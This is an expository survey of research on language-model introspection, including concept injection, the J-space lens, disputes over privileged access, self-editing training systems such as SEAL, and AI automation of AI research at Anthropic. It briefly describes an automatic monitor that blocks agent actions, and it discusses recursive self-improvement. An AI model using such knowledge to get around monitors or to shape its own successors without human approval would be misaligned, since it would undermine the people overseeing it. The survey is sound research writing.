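### Replications and mechanisms in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have used models whose weights anyone can download. Macar and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Both models detected injections at moderate rates and, with several versions of the prompt, gave no false positives.

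The ability appeared only after *post-training*, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about as often in trials without an injection (42.3%) as in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each training stage, the ability first appeared after a stage that trains the model to prefer one answer over another.

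Post-training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect what the model was trained to deny about itself, not only a lack of access to its state.

They also found that the model detects injected vectors through some features that respond to them and suppress a group of "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts in later layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found the same split in the behaviour of large open models, which can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept, and then tend to name a common, concrete one.

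In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed earlier text, not while it wrote its answer. The model could still detect the injection.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could locate an injected vector without having to name the concept it represented. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a vector at one of them or none, and asked for the label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue. Averaged over several kinds of label, three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families located the injection in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. The rates would probably be lower for concepts in general, because the researchers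 had selected those that worked best. Some formats also produced many false positives. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

The researchers then looked at *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it chose. When the researchers made these later heads read from a different word, that word became the model's most frequent answer, so the location the model reports depends on where these heads read from.

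### Detecting that something is unusual

In concept injection, the model's state is unusual only in the trials with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated injection from unusual states by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the prompt's effects from an injection.

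Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. They also argue that no score on such a task could prove introspection in their strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own representations. They compare such representation with reflection in programming languages, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values it uses. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size would detect many injections without representing the activations.

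Such a rule would still be a very narrow kind of introspection under the definition used for the cache program, because it reads the system's current state and reports on it. The gaslight result also fits this definition. The models seem to read something about their state but not its cause, just as the cache program can print that its limit is 250 but not whether an operator or a fault changed it. Singh and colleagues are right that this falls short of a model monitoring its own thoughts. For the same reason, it is unresolved whether the models meet Lindsey's fourth criterion.

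Another concern is that injections are artificial, since models don't encounter them in training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the mechanism has a role beyond detecting injections. After extra training to report signals arising in their own processing, models used the same components for these reports as for detecting anomalies. This doesn't show that they did so before the extra training.

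### Predicting and describing their own behaviour

In some earlier experiments, researchers asked models about their behaviour without altering their activations. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to predict the first one's responses. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that the first model could use information about itself that its observed behaviour did not reveal.

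Singh and colleagues note another explanation, that a model could make these predictions by simulating its response and describing the result. A program that holds its own source code can do the same by running a copy of it, as in the self-improvement scheme of Zhang, Yuan and Zhang. This kind of self-prediction uses the model's weights but does not show whether the model can read its current activations. Lindsey therefore suggests calling it self-modelling and keeping "introspection" for access to internal states.

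In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways and then asked them about that behavior. A model trained to choose risky lotteries described its attitude as "risk-seeking". In a later experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options by applying randomly generated weights to the options' attributes. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices.

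Because the weightings were random, the models could not have learned to describe them from ordinary text about language models. But the training that changed the behaviour may also have stored a description of it, just as an operator might change the cache limit and update the manual on the same day. The report would then be a correct self-description. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that the models might be using stored self-knowledge.

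A further experiment makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Wang and colleagues produced the risk-seeking behaviour by adding a single learned vector to the model's activations, and the model could still describe its tendency. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from introspection.

### The dispute over privileged access

In philosophy, you have *privileged access* to your own mental states if you can know them in a way other people can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which others can only infer from your face, your words or physical measurements. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything similar and whether introspection requires it.

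In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested whether language models have privileged access to their own linguistic knowledge. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to sentences with its answers when asked whether those sentences are grammatical. If models had privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than another model's. The study did not find this. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises the result as showing that any advantage came mostly from similarity between models. Song's group raised the same objection to Binder's experiment, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model.

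In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a less demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token.

Song and colleagues replied that anyone who read the sentence could estimate the temperature, because a high temperature tends to produce odder text. They define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about an AI's internal states than any process that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing.

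The same objection applies to experiments by Ji-An and colleagues. They sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words did as well or better. When they chose groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always picking the more common label.

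Song and colleagues are right that the temperature example isn't introspection. It isn't by this reference's definition either, because the model reads its output and not its state. But their definition makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. An operator with a debugger can read the cache limit with as little computation as the program can, yet the program's own reading is still introspection. On Song's definition, a new tool for reading activations with little computation could end a model's introspection without changing the model. Comparing the model with an outsider is more useful for checking the evidence. If an outsider can give the same answers from the text alone, those answers aren't evidence that the model read its state.

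Concept injection passes this check, because the text contains no information about the injection.

### Which states a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how much a small change in the activations at a given layer alters the chance of producing that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one vector per word. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the table of derivatives it uses. The *J-space* is what can be represented by combining a small number of these vectors. About 25 of them are typically active at a time.

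In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the activation pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little effect on what it reports.

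Some of this follows from the method, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the vectors for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". Swapping the spider vector with the ant vector changed the answer from 8 to 6.

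Other abilities do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for Spanish with the one for French. The model then reported that the passage was in French. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

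A similar experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. While continuing one of them, the model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but not where the model broke its lines.

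A model can use information about a line's width without having it in a reportable form, and can put it into that form when a question requires it. The model can report only what enters the J-space, much as a 3-Lisp program can reach only what its interpreter has terms for. The steps it uses to add 36 and 59 may never enter the J-space, which would explain why it gives a textbook explanation instead. This is a guess, since the addition study used a different model. The lens also can't detect concepts that need more than one token, so it may miss some reportable states.

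### Can a model control its activations on request?

Lindsey also asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about a particular word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The activations resembled the vector for aquariums more strongly when models were told to think about the word, but still resembled it slightly when they were told not to. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the resemblance faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the sentence. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

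Gurnee and colleagues got similar results with a harder task. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. A concept appeared less when they told a model to ignore it than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more than when they left it out of the prompt.

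This control may not be fully deliberate. In some tests by Gurnee and colleagues, mentioning a concept had nearly as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. Lindsey's control prompts, which mentioned the word in positive or negative phrases, produced much weaker differences than instructions did. But he accepts that a model may represent the word because it is preparing to write about it.

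This is at most a weak form of intercession, which here covers only changes to how a system operates. Processing an instruction changes the model's activations in ways that may not show in its output, but every prompt changes them. Keeping "aquariums" active is closer to adding a price to the cache than to raising the cache limit. Silently working through a sum is a stronger candidate for intercession, since the model has organised its processing to do two tasks at once. In both cases the weights stay the same, and the user chose what the model should hold in mind.

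### Editing what the report is based on

Concept injection is an upward test of whether a model's self-reports reflect a change made to its internal state. Models pass it some of the time. The downward test is whether editing the model's representation of itself changes how the model works, and the result depends on what counts as that representation.

Replacing "carried the 1" in the model's written explanation with a correct account of the two paths would not change how the model adds, because its weights would stay the same. The correction could still affect later answers, since the model reads the text of the conversation, but so could any other text.

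The J-space does better because, as in 3-Lisp, the same representation is used for both reasoning and reporting. Swapping spider for ant changed the model's reasoning, and swapping soccer for rugby changed its report. But the vector for spider represents an animal, not the model itself, so editing it is no more reflective than editing a price in the cache.

Vectors for words about the model's own processing would be better candidates. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the ten strongest words in the lens at 58% of the places they checked, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing the strongest J-space vectors made the narration more detached and mechanical, though it stayed fluent. But removing them had the same effect on the model's descriptions of other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from someone who had not written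 in years. These vectors may therefore represent experience in general, not specifically the model's own.

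## Models that change their weights or build their successors

A language model's weights stay the same while it answers questions or rewrites its scaffold. Changing them takes a training run, which people normally design. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model does part of this design. The model writes the text for its own next round of training, and in one experiment it also chose the training settings.

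### How SEAL works

In the first experiment, the model has to absorb the contents of a short passage so that it can answer questions later without seeing the passage. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, one implication is that work began in about 1924. SEAL's name for the list is a *self-edit*.
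2. A training program *fine-tunes* a copy of the model on the passage and the list, meaning that it trains the copy a little further on this text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage from memory, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers.
4. The training program takes the best of five self-edits for each passage and fine-tunes the original model to write more like them.

The first three steps form an inner loop, θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the weights, SE is the self-edit and SFT is the fine-tuning. The fourth step is an outer loop of *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward depends on how well θ′ does on the questions. During this training, the edited copy is used only for testing, and the next round starts from the original model, which has become better at writing self-edits.

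Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They tested 974 questions on 200 passages, fine-tuning on either one passage at a time or all 200 together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
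| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. Adding its implications helped, and reinforcement learning made those implications more useful. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions, so I wouldn't be surprised if it disappeared when the experiment was repeated. The lead on 200 passages is larger.

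The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation and must apply the same rule to a new grid. Here the model (Llama-3.2-1B) wrote each self-edit as a list of settings, which specified whether to add rotated or resized versions of the examples, how fast to learn, how many times to go through the data, and which tokens to learn from. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, it wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% when the model was given the examples without any change to its weights.

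These percentages measure how often the model found settings that worked. They are not scores on ARC as a whole, because Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that the model could solve given good settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all of them.

SEAL takes a lot of computation because every self-edit needs its own fine-tuning run and test, which take 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages, five self-edits each and three repetitions required 750 runs, which took about six hours on two H100 processors. Someone also has to supply questions and answers for every passage.

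In a further test, a single model received the updates one after another. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it was trained on new ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, but never collapsed completely.

### Changing weights without reading them

The reward for a self-edit depends on both the passage and the current weights, but the model's input contains only the passage. Zweiger and colleagues explain that including the model's roughly seven billion weights is infeasible.

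When SEAL applies its updates in sequence, a model changes its own weights without reading them. This is intercession without introspection of what it changes, as in the machine code that overwrote cell 40. The model has even less control than that program, whose instruction in cell 12 specified a cell and a new number. A SEAL model supplies text, and the training program calculates which weights to change and by how much.

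Reinforcement learning arguably gives the model some knowledge of itself, since the model learns to write text that suits its own weights. But this knowledge comes from past trials. Zweiger and colleagues point out that records of which self-edits worked can become outdated as the weights change, so they collected new ones in every round. A model reading its current weights wouldn't have this problem. GPT-4.1, which also had no access to Qwen's weights, wrote training text that was nearly as good as Qwen's for single passages.

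The model's lack of access to its own weights may contribute to forgetting. It can't look up which weights hold earlier passages, so it can't write a self-edit that avoids changing those weights. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge, or restricting the directions in which training may move the weights. Neither method requires introspection.

### Letting the model choose how to train

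In SEAL, people wrote the instruction that told the model to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write such instructions itself, along with some of the training settings. In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates, filled each one three times for every passage, and learned from the results. In one version, the model was also given the two best and two worst templates so far.

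With that archive, accuracy peaked at 45.1%. This beat SEAL's "implications" template but not the best human-written template, which reached 50.3%. That template asks the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. Without the archive, the model only matched the "implications" template. In both versions the templates soon became very similar, and the archive could speed this up. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty explicitly.

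The training algorithm itself stayed fixed, as it does in ThetaEvolve, which reportedly updates a model by reinforcement learning while searching for better solutions to a problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports that TTT-Discover also adapts a model's weights to one problem. In these systems, what a model learns from next depends on its own attempts, but people chose the rule that turns those attempts into new weights.

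### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

A model can also work on the code that trains other models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that runs on two Gemini models. The agent keeps a database of programs, shows some of them to the models, and asks for changes. Automatic evaluators run and score each new program, and the scores influence which programs appear in later prompts. The weights of the Gemini models don't change during the search.

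One of AlphaEvolve's programs divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces more efficiently. This sped up an important procedure in Gemini's training by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%, so the procedure probably accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. Google DeepMind notes that AlphaEvolve helped in this way to train the models it is based on.

The improvement reduces the computing power needed to train later Gemini models. It doesn't itself make them better at proposing programs, although the company could use the saved computing power for that. To find the improvement, AlphaEvolve needed the code, a way to time it, and a check that the results were still correct, but no information about its own weights or activations.

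### How much of the work models do at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code was more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines entering production that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. It may be too low, because the records have gaps and automatic tools wrote some of the other lines. But it covers the company's code in general, and engineers still direct and review much of the work. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

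How well a model chooses the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's step 64% of the time. When the researcher's step had been strong, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

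In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that goes from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

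"Leads" somewhat overstates the AI's role, since a person still sets the task. The figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic based the index on its own documents and Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Other measures track how much people use AI. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by Anthropic employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

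### Whether models are improving faster

A model could write most of a company's code without speeding up development of the next model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

The newest estimate is close to that threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but cautioned that this share was very uncertain. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimate doesn't clearly conflict with the system card, because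 the interval includes values above and below two.

The estimate warrants caution because the index behind it uses tasks that are easy to check, where models may have improved more than elsewhere, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, to protect confidential information, so readers have to take more on trust than usual. Staff impressions are a poor substitute for that evidence. Some employees estimated in Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing.

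Being faster than last year also doesn't mean that the process will keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would do so with no growth in human labour or computing power. Let A be the efficiency of training algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which A improves, and C the capabilities of the resulting AI. The condition is

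ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how much easier or harder past discoveries make new ones. The product measures the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.3 and ε(C, A) is 0.8. If ε(Ȧ, C) is 0.5, the total is 0.7 and growth slows down. If models become more useful for research and ε(Ȧ, C) rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. A shortage of people, data or computing power could lower the total again. For the same reason, fully automating research might not speed up growth if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

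Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to become self-sustaining and accelerate, each additional point on a capability index from Epoch AI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out such an acceleration soon.

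### Which unit is the self

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. According to a note by two METR researchers (METR, 2026), some people use the term more loosely for any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Whether any of these processes is *self*-modification depends on how one defines the self.

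If "the model" means one set of weights, Claude Opus 5.5 does not change when it writes code that makes its successor learn faster. This would remain true at AL5, with no person involved at any stage. Von Neumann's parent machine likewise stays the same while its offspring gets the new unit. SEAL's sequential updates are different because they change the same weights that produced the training text.

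A deployed system includes more than a model. The Claude service also has a scaffold, stored memories and monitoring software, and it continues when Anthropic replaces the model. If the old model wrote part of the training code for the new one, the service has contributed to a change in itself. But it did not train or install the new model by itself, because Anthropic employees, who are not part of the service, chose the goals, approved the code and decided on the release.

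If the self is Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, computers and models, the entire cycle takes place inside it and counts as intercession, because the company is changing how it operates. But this definition also covers Anthropic in 2021, when people wrote all the training code by hand, and any other firm that improves its own tools. The automation index is informative because it estimates how much of the company's work on itself is done through its models.

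A good deal of confusion comes from switching between the organisation and the model partway through an argument. The claim "Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research" describes how work is divided within an organisation. It does not imply that any model has changed its own weights or has any information about them. This distinction makes no difference to Cunningham and colleagues' equation, because a discovery speeds up later research whether or not it changes the model that made it.

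### When researchers' inspection counts as introspection

Whether research on a model's internals counts as introspection also depends on whether the unit is the model or the company. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition, Haiku did not learn anything from the results. The tracing was outside inspection for the model but introspection for the company, since one part of the organisation was reading the state of another part.

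A deployed system would introspect in this way if it ran the tracing tool on its own current activations. The result might go to a monitor or back to the model. Pasting last year's findings into the model's prompt would give it only a self-description, possibly of a model the company has since replaced. In concept injection, a model that reports the injected concept is reading its own state, while the researchers who measure its activations are reading that state from outside.

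An automatic monitor checks every action on Anthropic's main agent platform before it takes effect. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions analysed from August. Because the monitor is part of the deployed system, the platform is reading its own activity, and blocking an action is intercession, although an individual agent does not read anything about itself when its action fails.

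Outside evaluators can have the same access as insiders without being part of the self. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes plans to place evaluators from other organisations inside Anthropic, with access comparable to that of its employees. If an evaluator and an employee then read the same activations, only the employee's reading would be introspection by the company. The evaluator's report would be a description from outside, though it could still be more reliable.

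The case is less clear when a model does the inspecting. Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 studies activations recorded from another run of the same model. The runs share weights, so anything the agent learns about the weights applies to itself. But the activations belong to the other run, so studying them is like one Python program examining another's variables. If the agent examines a model still in training, the weights differ too, and its findings may not be true of the agent itself.
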